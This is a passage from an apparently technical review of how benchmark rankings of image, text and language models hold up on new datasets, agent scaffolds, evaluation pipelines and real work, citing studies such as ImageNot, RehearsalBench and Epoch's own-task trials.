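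The source ranking was itself unstable. Kvasir is split into two halves, called folds, with videos from different patients. Researchers train on one fold and test on the other, then swap. The rankings from the two folds agreed at only 0.57. The other three figures use averages over both folds, which removes some of the noise, so they are not directly comparable with this one. By the standard formula for averaging two equally noisy measurements, two rankings that each average two folds should agree at about 2 × 0.573/1.573, or 0.73. The agreement with Galar is therefore about as good as we would expect from repeating the experiment on new Kvasir patients.

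The low agreement with CV2024 looks real, but eleven models are too few to establish it. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.5 to 0.7 for the coefficient of 0.19 and 0.2 to 0.9 for the coefficient of 0.70. Hanson and Jha warn against reading much into single coefficients. Their advice to report rankings on several independent datasets is sound even if the low agreement is due to chance, because nobody could have known from the Kvasir results which outside dataset would agree.

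### Noisy labels in images and in relation extraction

Wrong training labels can turn the correlation negative, as Sanyal and colleagues argued in the theory described earlier. In one of their experiments, they trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below five. They gave most digits a colour that matched the label, changed some labels at random, and trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The new test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, networks that did better on the old data also did better on the new data, but when many were wrong, they did worse on the new data. The satellite experiment involved more than 400 networks, a planted link between region and label, and label noise at a rate of 0.5. These conditions are harsh and artificial, and noisy labels without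 the planted link did not turn the correlation negative.

*Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues, 2025) may contain a natural case of reversal. It studies relation extraction, the task of the slot-filling classifiers, and compares DeBERTa, a language model often adapted for classification, with LLaMA 3.1 8B, a general one about 26 times as large. The researchers trained both models on one dataset and tested them on others, using biographical relations such as place of birth. Human annotators labelled TACRED-RE, which contains news and web text. A program labelled NYT, a set of *New York Times* sentences, by looking up each pair of names in a database. This produces errors. For example, a sentence in which a man "died on Sunday at his home in Warsaw" is labelled as giving his place of birth. The third dataset, Biographical, comes from Wikipedia and also has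 automatic labels.

These are the macro F1 scores (DeBERTa / LLaMA):

| Trained on | Tested on NYT | Tested on TACRED-RE | Tested on Biographical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYT | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.26 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.30 |
| TACRED-RE | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.69 |

(The first two columns of scores cover six relations and the last covers four.)

When trained on NYT, LLaMA leads by 6 points on NYT but trails by 18 on Biographical. Arzt and colleagues attribute this reversal to LLaMA, the larger model, fitting NYT's wrong labels more closely, the mechanism Sanyal and colleagues describe. Models trained on TACRED-RE's human labels keep their order on both other datasets, though they tie at 0.70 in a wider comparison with Biographical that covers nine relations. Comparing the datasets' vocabulary would not have predicted the reversal, because Biographical shares more vocabulary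 with NYT than with TACRED-RE.

The NYT-trained LLaMA stays far ahead of DeBERTa on TACRED-RE, which fits less well with the explanation that it memorised errors, since those errors should have hurt it there too. The comparison also uses only two models, each trained once, and some of the test labels in Biographical are wrong. It is good evidence that a large reversal can happen in relation extraction between two collections of edited prose, but weaker evidence about the cause.

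### Retraining the models on the new data

A benchmark can also rank methods instead of finished models. To test such a ranking, researchers retrain each architecture on the new data and compare the results. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) does this with a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible at the same scale. The dataset has 1,000 classes, none of which occur in ImageNet, with 1,000 images each from a general crawl of the web. A program chose images whose captions resembled the class definition, and no person checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

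Nine well-known architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones such as ConvNeXt, ranked in the same order when trained from scratch on ImageNot as they did on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the relative gains were almost the same. When each accuracy is divided by AlexNet's, the two sets of results correlate at *r* = 0.99.

Researchers who know what ranking to expect can produce it by tuning the models until they get it. To guard against this, Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the number of tuning runs per architecture in advance. They widened the range of settings only if some model failed to train, and then they widened it for every model. These rules make the match with ImageNet's ranking more convincing, but some architectures may have run with poor settings, since ImageNet's own results reflect over a decade of tuning.

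The ImageNot result suggests that ConvNeXt would still have been recognized as a good design if it had been trained and tested on ImageNot instead of ImageNet. A pipeline developer who installs a finished classifier and runs it on forum posts faces a different question, because the developer does not retrain it. Its weights contain whatever it learned from the old data, including shortcuts that no longer work, and the ImageNot experiment did not test how such a model would rank. The slot-filling classifiers of 2015 were also run on new data without retraining.

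The training corpus can affect which model to choose. On Biographical, DeBERTa leads LLaMA by 18 points when both are trained on NYT, but LLaMA leads by 7 when both are trained on TACRED-RE. When both are trained on Biographical itself, DeBERTa leads by 1 point. A ranking of retrained models would be the right guide only for a team with enough labels to train on the new corpus.

Retraining does not guarantee a stable order either. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 architectures pretrained on ImageNet, trained each further on six practical tasks, and tuned the settings extensively. Over all 19, better ImageNet models mostly did better on the new tasks as well. Among those with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the relation was weak:

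| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Points gained per ImageNet point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals in wildlife cameras | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins under the microscope | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The correlation on the satellite task was probably weak because most models already scored above 99%, which left little room for improvement. This does not explain the eye-disease result, because models improved clearly on that task with more varied training images, larger images and extra data, so a better architecture could also have improved them. Fang and colleagues also repeated an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment with their own procedure and found the strong correlation that others had reported. The weak correlations therefore seem to come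 from the tasks rather than from how they trained the models.

Fang and colleagues suspect that the origin of the images matters. ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNot contain pictures from the web, while the six tasks use images that specialists collected for a purpose. The training sets for these tasks are also small, with fewer than 50,000 images each. Fang and colleagues mention an earlier study of 500 architectures, on datasets that partly came from outside the web, where ImageNet accuracy predicted performance poorly for models trained from scratch and better for models pretrained on ImageNet. So the perfect match on ImageNot may apply more to large collections of web photos than to retraining in general.

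### Why a wide range of models raises the correlation

Fang and colleagues got a strong trend and a weak one from the same experiment by leaving out the weak models. Some simple arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose a model's score on any dataset is its general quality plus a deviation that is specific to that dataset. Let *s* be the standard deviation of quality among the models and *e* the standard deviation of the deviations, which are independent between datasets. The expected correlation between the scores on two datasets is then

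*r* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

If *e* is 2 points throughout, the result depends entirely on which models take part:

| Standard deviation of quality | Expected *r* | Pairs in opposite orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 0.96 | 9% |
| 5 points | 0.86 | 17% |
| 2 points | 0.50 | 33% |
| 1 point | 0.20 | 44% |

(The last column assumes that quality and deviations both follow bell curves.)

In every row, the new dataset shifts each model's score by the same typical amount. A researcher who tests everything from AlexNet onwards is in the top row and reports that rankings are stable. But a developer choosing between a few good candidates is near the bottom, where the benchmark's order is not much better than chance, even though the correlation over the whole field is 0.96.

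*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) shows the effect within one set of text models. Its dataset contains 62,899 documents that language models wrote to order, with library-style labels. Bommarito tested 24 embedding models, which turn a document into a list of numbers, and fitted a simple classifier on top of each. Two of the 24 are plain word-counting methods. One task was to name a document's subject from 21 classes, and another was to name its genre or form from 133. Genre was far harder, with a best macro F1 of 0.26 against 0.89 for subject, but the model rankings on the two tasks still correlated at ρ = 0.815.

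Calculated from the published scores for each half of the list, ρ is 0.90 for the twelve models that ranked lowest on subject and 0.44 for the twelve that ranked highest. EmbeddingGemma-300M came first on both tasks, but the models that came second and third on subject came eighth and thirteenth on genre. Twelve models give only a rough estimate, but a weaker correlation is to be expected among the top twelve because their subject scores lie within about five points of each other. Bommarito had run into this problem earlier, when the first nine models to finish, all of them small, gave a correlation of only 0.450. It rose to 0.815 once the rest were included.

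SHELF also offers some evidence across different collections of text. Across 21 models, the subject ranking on SHELF agreed at 0.870 with a ranking on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, and at 0.765 with one on library catalogue records. Many documents in SHELF contain the words of their own labels. Deleting those words lowered the scores by about 3.4 points, but the rankings before and after agreed at 0.987. These figures are encouraging for rankings of text models, but the models tested range from old general-purpose ones to recent ones built for this kind of work, so the figures are little evidence of whether the order of the top models is stable.

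In their second experiment, at the bottom of the table, Hanson and Jha trained 11 versions of two backbones on CV2024 and found a ρ of −0.21 between CV2024 and Galar. On Galar, nine of the 11 versions had macro F1 scores within two points of each other. In repeat runs of similar models, chance differences in training alone produced a standard deviation of roughly one point. Most of the versions were therefore too close to rank, so the negative correlation does not mean that rankings on CV2024 are backwards.

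Models with similar scores can keep their order on a new dataset, because the order depends on *e* as much as on *s*. The models that ranked fifth to thirteenth on the old ImageNet test lie within two points of each other, yet only one neighbouring pair swapped places on Recht and colleagues' new images. The new test was a careful copy of the old one, and the deviations were tiny. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, models up to 13 points apart on ImageNet had almost no common order on several tasks, so the deviations must have been large compared with the differences in general quality.

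Those deviations can come from chance or from a model's real strengths. If two leading models change places because of sampling error, a developer can reasonably choose either, and a larger test set will settle their order. But if one is truly better at the new task, a developer who relied on the old benchmark may have chosen the wrong model. Fang and colleagues found signs of real strengths. On five of their six tasks, a model's average result on the other five helped to predict its score even after they accounted for ImageNet accuracy. The practical tasks therefore ranked models in a partly shared order that ImageNet accuracy did not capture.

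### Training every model on the task before the test

Another reason language models rank differently on similar benchmarks is that some have practised the kind of question in the test and others have not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed removing this difference by training every model on the task before testing it, a procedure called train-before-test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, report that in earlier work this brought the rankings on related benchmarks closer together.

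The original method needs labelled training examples, and the choice of examples can matter more than the model. When Wang and Heckel trained one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, its accuracy on a test called MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. Their own version needs a single labelled example and uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two steps:

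1. The model practises on the one labelled question until it has learned what form the answer should take.
2. It answers each question in the benchmark several times. The most frequent answer counts as correct, and the model gets a reward for agreeing with it, so this step needs no labels.

With this method, the choice of the labelled example changed the MATH500 result by less than one point. The second step uses the test questions, which could have inflated the scores. Wang and Heckel checked this by training on half the questions and testing on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were nearly equal.

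They applied the method to open models from five families and compared the rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The models ranked very differently on the two sets before the extra training, and much more alike after it. The rankings on GSM8K and a close variant agreed both before and after. So at least part of the original disagreement came from differences in practice with the question format rather than in mathematical ability.

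The method also changed the ranking of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and specially trained versions of it. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. When Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same preparation, most of the gap disappeared and the original beat several of the others. A few differences remained, notably the lead of a version trained on a stronger model's answers.

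Despite these results, the direct rankings are still valid for a team that will use a model without further training. A model that has never seen the required answer format will fail in a working system for the same reason it fails the test. A team that plans to train its model on the task should compare candidates after that training.

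## Benchmark rankings compared with today's working systems

Many developers now build on language models they do not train themselves. They choose a model by its benchmark scores and run it inside an agent, a program that has the model work through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. Recent checks of whether models keep their benchmark order in later results found rank correlations from −0.13 to 0.92. These checks measured different outcomes, from scores on a hidden test to forecasts of what happened at real organizations, and most samples were small.

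### Public and hidden rankings in an agent competition

The CODS-2025 competition drew 149 teams, who entered agents for industrial maintenance. Entries were ranked on a public leaderboard and by a hidden evaluation. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) compare the two rankings in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*. Spearman's ρ between them was 0.69 over 20 teams on the planning track and −0.13 over 13 teams on the execution track.

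The 95% interval for the execution result runs from −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues call the result only suggestive. The planning result is firmer. Public planning scores took only eight different values, so many teams were tied. Ties lower ρ, but they can't explain a value of 0.69 by themselves. If the hidden evaluation had separated every team without reversing the public order of any two, ρ would have been at least 0.85, however the teams were distributed among the eight public scores. Hidden scores also averaged 11.3 points below public ones.

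The outcome in this comparison is still a test score from the same family of tasks, and nobody measured whether the agents kept any machines running. A study by Bandel and colleagues, which Patel and colleagues cite, also used only test scores. Its agent rankings on six varied benchmarks agreed with each other at between 0.32 and 0.85, which suggests that a developer's choice of agent can depend heavily on which benchmark they consult.

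Patel and colleagues propose judging leaderboards by predictive validity, the correlation between the ranking on the benchmark's own tasks and the ranking on new ones. They describe three tests of increasing severity, which they have not yet run:

- Hold back a random part of the benchmark.
- Hold back a whole type of equipment, ranking agents on chillers and testing them on hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the questions, for example by renaming "Chiller 6" as "Unit-CHX-06".

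They would drop their concern if ρ reached 0.85 on two of the three. But a correlation describes a benchmark and a whole set of agents, so it can't rank one agent against another. To rank agents, they suggest a score that starts from an agent's average and subtracts a penalty if its rank varies between tests. An agent that came last in every test would get no penalty, so the score depends heavily on the weights, which they don't specify. They also cite the rebuilt ImageNet test as a case where ranks fell, but in that experiment the scores fell and the ranks barely changed.

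### Forecasting 33 real organizational changes

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) reports the highest correlation. Their benchmark simulates the call centers of 14 fictional banks. Every model forecasts how the same changes, such as cutting two staff or adding an AI voice agent, would affect outcomes like waiting time. For each effect, the model gives a best guess and a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time.

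The score for a range is its width, plus ten times its distance from the true value if it misses. Lower scores are better. A range 4 points wide that misses by 1 point scores 14, while a range 10 points wide that contains the true value scores 10. Models therefore score better when the widths of their ranges reflect how uncertain their predictions are.

Siddiqui and Perera then had 12 models forecast 33 changes that real organizations had made. In sixteen, software teams adopted AI coding tools. Nine took place at government contact centers, six were randomized workplace trials, and two were at a US bank. They disguised the organizations and excluded 29 combinations of model and change where the model seemed to have prior knowledge of the outcome.

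The benchmark and real-change rankings correlated at ρ = 0.92 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.92, from resampling the real changes). The interval's upper end equals the estimate because resampling can hardly raise a value so close to 1. Leaving out the two changes at the US bank lowers ρ to 0.73. These two are arguably also the least independent of the benchmark, since Siddiqui and Perera had validated their simulator against the same bank's records.

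The middle of the real-change ranking is unstable. The models in fourth to eighth place had nearly equal scores, and a test of whether the 12 models differed at all on the real changes gave p = 0.07. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes. The same five models were at the top of both rankings and the same three came last, so the benchmark was better at separating strong forecasters from weak ones than at ordering models of similar ability. One would expect this when the models range from flagships to small, cheap ones, as in the image experiments.

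The comparison with two other ways of ranking the same models is more informative. One is LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers.

| Ranking | Pairs of models in the same order as on the real changes |
| --- | --- |
| RehearsalBench | 89% of 66 pairs |
| Price per unit of output | 67% of 66 pairs |
| LMArena | 60% of 55 pairs |

Random ordering would get half the pairs right, so LMArena's general ranking was little help here. Siddiqui and Perera added the LMArena comparison after the fact, because their plan had required a leaderboard that lists every model. Still, a benchmark that tested the relevant skill did much better than one that tested general appeal, even though two thirds of the real changes had nothing to do with call centers.

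Some of what carried over from the simulation to the real changes may be a habit of giving sensibly wide ranges. The share of a model's ranges that contained the true value in the simulation correlated at 0.78 with the share that did for the real changes. A model that forecasts changes well can also still recommend poor ones. In the simulation, GPT-6 Luna's forecasts improved on a forecast of no effect by 59%, close to Claude Haiku 5.5's 62%. Haiku's plans saved at least 5% of the banks' costs, but Luna's saved only 0.7% because many of them cost more than doing nothing. No organization carried out any model's plan, so the 0.92 is evidence only about forecasts.

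### Two models level on an index and 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one index of model ability. In October 2026, its staff also gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model had about the context a new employee would get, its own workspace, and one attempt per task (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of items on a grading list that the finished work satisfies. The two leaders, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tied at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

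In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two new models were roughly level on the index, where *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

| | Epoch's index | Epoch's own tasks |
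| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |

Neither pair is a rank reversal. In October the index showed a small gap where the work showed none, and in November the work showed a large gap that the index did not. Chance could account for some of this. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Two equally good models could then easily differ by 10 points, but would rarely differ by 17.

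The choice of tasks also affects rankings. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing the task lowers Fable 5.1's average relative to any model that fails it, so October's tie may slightly understate Fable 5.1's performance.

An index can also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an earlier version of the index on which GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The overall score depends on the mix of fields, just as a score on a mixed corpus depends on its shares of news and forums, so the overall lead is not relevant to a developer who works only on software.

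Another test of professional work ranks the November models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), but call it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law, and left out government and real estate. Both rankings may well be right for their own mix of tasks.

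In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for the German public sector that is closer to the intended use. They tested 39 models on ten German datasets, some of them private and drawn from fields of public administration. Different models came first on summarizing, answering questions and extracting topics, so even a benchmark made for one kind of office doesn't identify a single best model for it. They didn't measure how the models perform once civil servants use them.

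How success is counted can also change which model ranks first. Hong and colleagues point out that a human employee's work at 65% would be sent back. No model met Epoch's standard on any task in the November round, so all six tied at zero when counted by finished tasks. Suppose model A satisfies 80% of the items on each of ten tasks, while model B satisfies all of them on three tasks and half on the other seven. A has the higher average, 80% to 65%, but B has completed three tasks and A none. An employer who has to check and repair every result might prefer A, while one who wants to hand over whole tasks needs B.

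### New rankings from the same questions

A ranking can change even if the models answer the same questions. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. They found 15 recurring kinds of choices in the evaluation software that alter a score without any change in the model.

One benchmark's software stops a model's output at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut off its output and recorded an empty answer. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

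Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models with the same rules for prompts, output length, extracting answers and scoring wherever the benchmarks allowed it. The questions and correct answers stayed the same. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

Several models' scores must have changed relative to the rest, because one faulty result can't explain the figure. If a single model rises from last place to first, each of the other nine drops by only one rank. But the figure does not mean that rankings usually change drastically, since each model had eight benchmarks on which its rank could change, and models with similar scores can easily swap places.

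The typical effect of a single evaluation choice is much smaller than the largest effect. Among affected models, changing the rule for extracting the answer shifted the score by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. On multiple-choice questions, switching between reading the model's probabilities for each option and letting it write its answer shifted the score by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. A median shift could reorder models with close scores. The extreme shifts mostly come from faults that a developer could spot by reading a few of the model's raw answers.

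Scoring rules also explain much of the disagreement between two benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench. They have two pairs of very similar tasks, but Kendall's τ between the model rankings was only 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other. Excluding ties, more than a third of the model pairs were in opposite orders. Berriche and colleagues trace this largely to whether the scorer gives partial credit and whether it accepts a second name for the same thing. An evaluator who hadn't read the scoring code might have attributed the disagreement to different text.

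A shared set-up makes the comparison fairer, but Berriche and colleagues do not present theirs as the only correct one. Theirs uses another language model to judge the answers, and such judges make errors. Patel and colleagues cite an industrial benchmark on which agreement involving a language-model judge was 0.61 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts. The right set-up also depends on the use. If a company's own software cuts off output at the first line break, Qwen3.6 will fail in that software too, and the uncorrected ranking is the better guide.

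### The same model in different scaffolds

The software around an agent's model is called a scaffold. It tracks progress, provides tools and turns the model's output into actions. The model is one component of the agent's pipeline and the scaffold is the rest, much like the relation classifier and the stages around it in slot filling.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, ask how far a ranking of models depends on the scaffold. They analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and split the variation in them into parts: lasting differences between models (*M*), models suiting particular scaffolds (*C*), models suiting particular tasks (*T*), and a remainder (*E*). With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

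reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *C*/*s* + *E*/(*ts*)).

The result is 1 if the scores reflect only lasting differences between models, and near 0 if those differences are lost in the rest. How hard a task is for everyone doesn't appear, because it leaves the order alone. On the scale that Hardy and colleagues use, *E* is about 3.3. Suppose that *M* and *T* are 1 and *C* is 0.5:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability |
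| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.86 |

Adding two scaffolds helps more here than adding any number of tasks, because extra tasks never reduce *C*/*s*. In the real data, adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

The benchmarks' rankings had reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, meaning a given model in a given scaffold, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. A closely related measure, how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks, ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark. A developer who uses both the model and the scaffold from a leaderboard can therefore rely on its order much more than one who puts only the model into other software. Even the high reliabilities apply only to new tasks like those in the benchmark.

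Some of the lower figures are based on little data. USACO, a programming benchmark in the analysis, has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 24 models and 26 combinations, and only two models ran in both. Estimates for such benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions. Other benchmarks have more overlap, such as GAIA, where 13 of 21 models ran in both scaffolds.

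### Reward models and retrievers

Two other components of current systems have their own benchmarks. A reward model scores answers, and developers use it to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers. Its benchmark contains answers that people have already compared, and measures how often the reward model rates the better one higher. But developers want the training to produce a good language model, or the selection to produce a good answer.

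These can come apart because training and selection both seek out whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose that reward model A agrees with people more often than B overall, but gives its highest scores to a rare kind of bad answer, such as one with invented references. If 1% of the language model's answers are like this, about 2% of random pairs contain one, so the flaw hardly affects A's benchmark score. But suppose the system writes many answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score:

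| Answers per question | Chance that at least one is of the overrated kind |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 2% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 200 | 87% |

With 200 answers per question, A would pick a bad one most of the time, so B could be the better choice even though A is better at choosing between two. Training can make this worse, since rewarding the bad answers A picks makes them more common. The slot-filling benchmark, built from earlier systems' answers, had a similar gap.

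A retriever finds passages that a language model uses to answer questions. Retrieval benchmarks typically measure how often a relevant passage appears near the top of the results, but the final answer is what matters. For example, retriever A might put the needed passage in the top ten for 90% of questions and retriever B for 80%, while the figures for the top three are 60% and 70%. Even on the same documents, A would rank higher on a benchmark that counts the top ten, but B would be better for a system whose language model reads only three passages.

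A small comparison by Patel and colleagues shows how much the retrieval stage can matter. On ten maintenance scenarios, Llama-4-Maverick-17B reached 50–68% accuracy when the system searched once and about 90% when it could search in several steps. A weaker model, Granite-3-8B, reached 60% with the multi-step search, roughly matching the stronger model with a single search. Ten scenarios are too few to establish exact figures. The multi-step search was also slower, taking about two minutes per question with the stronger model, compared with 9 to 20 seconds for a single search.

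### When several things change at once

Most comparisons between benchmarks and real work change the tasks, text, tools and scoring all at once. Epoch's own tasks differ from its index in their subjects, the workspace the models had, and their use of hand grading. Any of these could have produced the 17-point gap. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has the same problem when comparing results over time. It measures the share of freelance projects that human judges say AI agents completed at least as well as a paid professional. The best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, but the newer models also ran in stronger scaffolds, so the rise can't all be credited to the models.

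A small example shows what is missing. Suppose that model A leads model B by 6 points on a benchmark and trails by 4 in use, where both the text and the scaffold are different. Running the two remaining combinations might give these leads for A:

| | Benchmark's scaffold | Scaffold in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark's text | +6 | +5 |
| Text in use | −3 | −4 |

Here the text accounts for nine of the ten points and the scaffold for one. If the +5 and the −3 had been swapped, the scaffold would account for nine. The original two results, +6 and −4, are the same in both cases, so collecting more examples of either would not show whether the text or the scaffold accounts for most of the difference.

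Some of the work above isolates one cause. For several of the faults they found, Berriche and colleagues scored the same stored answers under different rules, so only the scoring could have changed the result. Hardy and colleagues could estimate the scaffold's effect where the same models ran in two scaffolds on the same tasks. A test of domain mismatch would keep the models, the scaffold and the scoring fixed and change only the text. RehearsalBench comes closest, since the models forecast the effects of changes both times and Siddiqui and Perera scored the forecast ranges by the same basic rule. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same when the test moved from simulated banks to real organizations.

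## Choosing and tuning models with only old labelled data

Developers often have to choose a model before the new text has been labelled, so they cannot run a test that changes only the text. Participants in the 2015 slot-filling competition were in this position. Adel and Schütze argue that the old benchmark was therefore still worth using, even though its ranking did not match the pipeline's.

That is a good reason to use the old labels, but it is not evidence that they rank models correctly. In the 2015 results, the benchmark correctly placed the binary SVMs far above the multi-class one, but it was a poor guide to the order of CNNs a few points apart. Developers can therefore safely use old labels to discard weak models and find faults, but to choose among strong models, they need more from those labels than one overall score.

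### Splitting by year and by source

Adel and colleagues' benchmark comes with two ready-made splits, one by year and one by genre. The year split mimics the shift to 2015 on a smaller scale, because the share of examples from outside the news rose from 12.5% in 2012 and 2013 to 26.6% in 2014. A team can choose a model on the earlier years and check whether it is still a good choice on the 2014 data.

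Adel and colleagues report macro F1 for six models: the phrase matcher, the SVM, the CNN, the combination of all three, and two older baselines. All six kept the same order on this average score in 2014, although every model except the phrase matcher lost 12 to 15 points.

For single relations the picture is much worse. The SVM and the CNN had different scores on 18 of the 24 relations in 2012–13, and the leader changed on nine of them in 2014. The size of the earlier lead made a large difference:

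| Gap between SVM and CNN in 2012–13 | Relations | Same model ahead in 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points or more | 7 | 6 |
| 1 to 4 points | 11 | 3 |

Leads of under five points predicted the next year's winner no better than chance. The team had tuned both models on the 2012–13 examples, so some of the small leads may come from tuning. Tuning may also contribute to most leads that developers see on their own development data.

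A random split of all three years would hide this problem, since each part would contain the same mix of years. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of industrial data tables, compares random splits with splits by time and finds that the choice can change both the gaps between models and their ranking. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) recommends making the time between training and validation data similar to the time between training and use. To keep the newest examples for training, it validates on older ones. On average, this performed about as well as a random split, and the scores were far more stable. Validating on older examples works less well if the corpus is moving in one direction. Validating on 2012 would test slot-filling models on more news, although the developers expect more forum text.

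The year split also mixes several changes. In 2014, for example, the organizers began to accept answers inferred across documents, which probably reduced the number of usable examples. Developers can use the genre split to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the year if they compare sources within one year.

### Scores for each source

Developers should therefore report each model's results separately for every source, as counts of right, wrong and missed answers, since F1 scores can't simply be averaged. The published genre split groups web pages and forums together. Separating them would be useful for a move to forum text, and the identifiers of the source documents should make this possible.

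A ranking based on one source will differ somewhat from the overall ranking by chance, especially if the source supplied few examples. *STRABLE*, which ranks systems that make predictions from tables, checks for this in eight fields such as commerce and education. It compares each field's ranking with the overall one, then does the same for 200 random sets with as many tables as the field. Only food, with six tables, had a ranking that agreed clearly less with the overall one (τ = 0.27) than the rankings from its random sets did.

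Yet dividing the same benchmark by the length of its text entries almost completely scrambles the order. Rankings on the tables with the shortest entries and on those with the longest agreed at only 0.09, compared with about 0.86 for two random halves. Splitting by source name can miss the property that changes the rankings. For slot filling, it would be worth also splitting the old examples by sentence length, missing capitals or the distance between the two names. News articles with forum-like features may be more informative about forums than the few forum examples in the old data.

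### Holding out one source at a time

Developers who expect unfamiliar text could imitate the change of corpus by training on every source but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each source. They would then choose the model with the best average score. Experiments give little support for choosing models this way, although it seems closer to real use than testing on a mixture of familiar sources.

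Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time and trained nine methods on the rest, with 20 random settings per method. They then chose among the settings in three ways:

- Pooled validation: set aside a fifth of each training domain and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on the combined set.
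- Leave-one-domain-out: choose the setting with the best average on training domains left out in turn.
- Oracle: choose on labelled examples from the hidden domain, which is impossible without new labels and serves only as a reference.

The whole experiment took 45,900 neural networks. These are the accuracies for ordinary training, which no other method beat by more than a point on average:

| Way of choosing | All seven collections | Without Colored MNIST |
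| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Pooled validation did better, but most of its advantage comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label differs between domains. On the other six collections, the gap is less than one point. Even choosing models with labels from the hidden domain would have gained only 1.2 points on those six.

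The model selection method can also change how training methods rank. Invariant risk minimization, which is designed to ignore cues whose meaning varies between domains, ranks eighth of nine under pooled validation and second under the oracle, again because of Colored MNIST. A published ranking of training methods therefore partly reflects how well the developers could tune each one.

Pooled validation is still common. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports that most studies in its field use it and warns that the validation set may not represent the target data.

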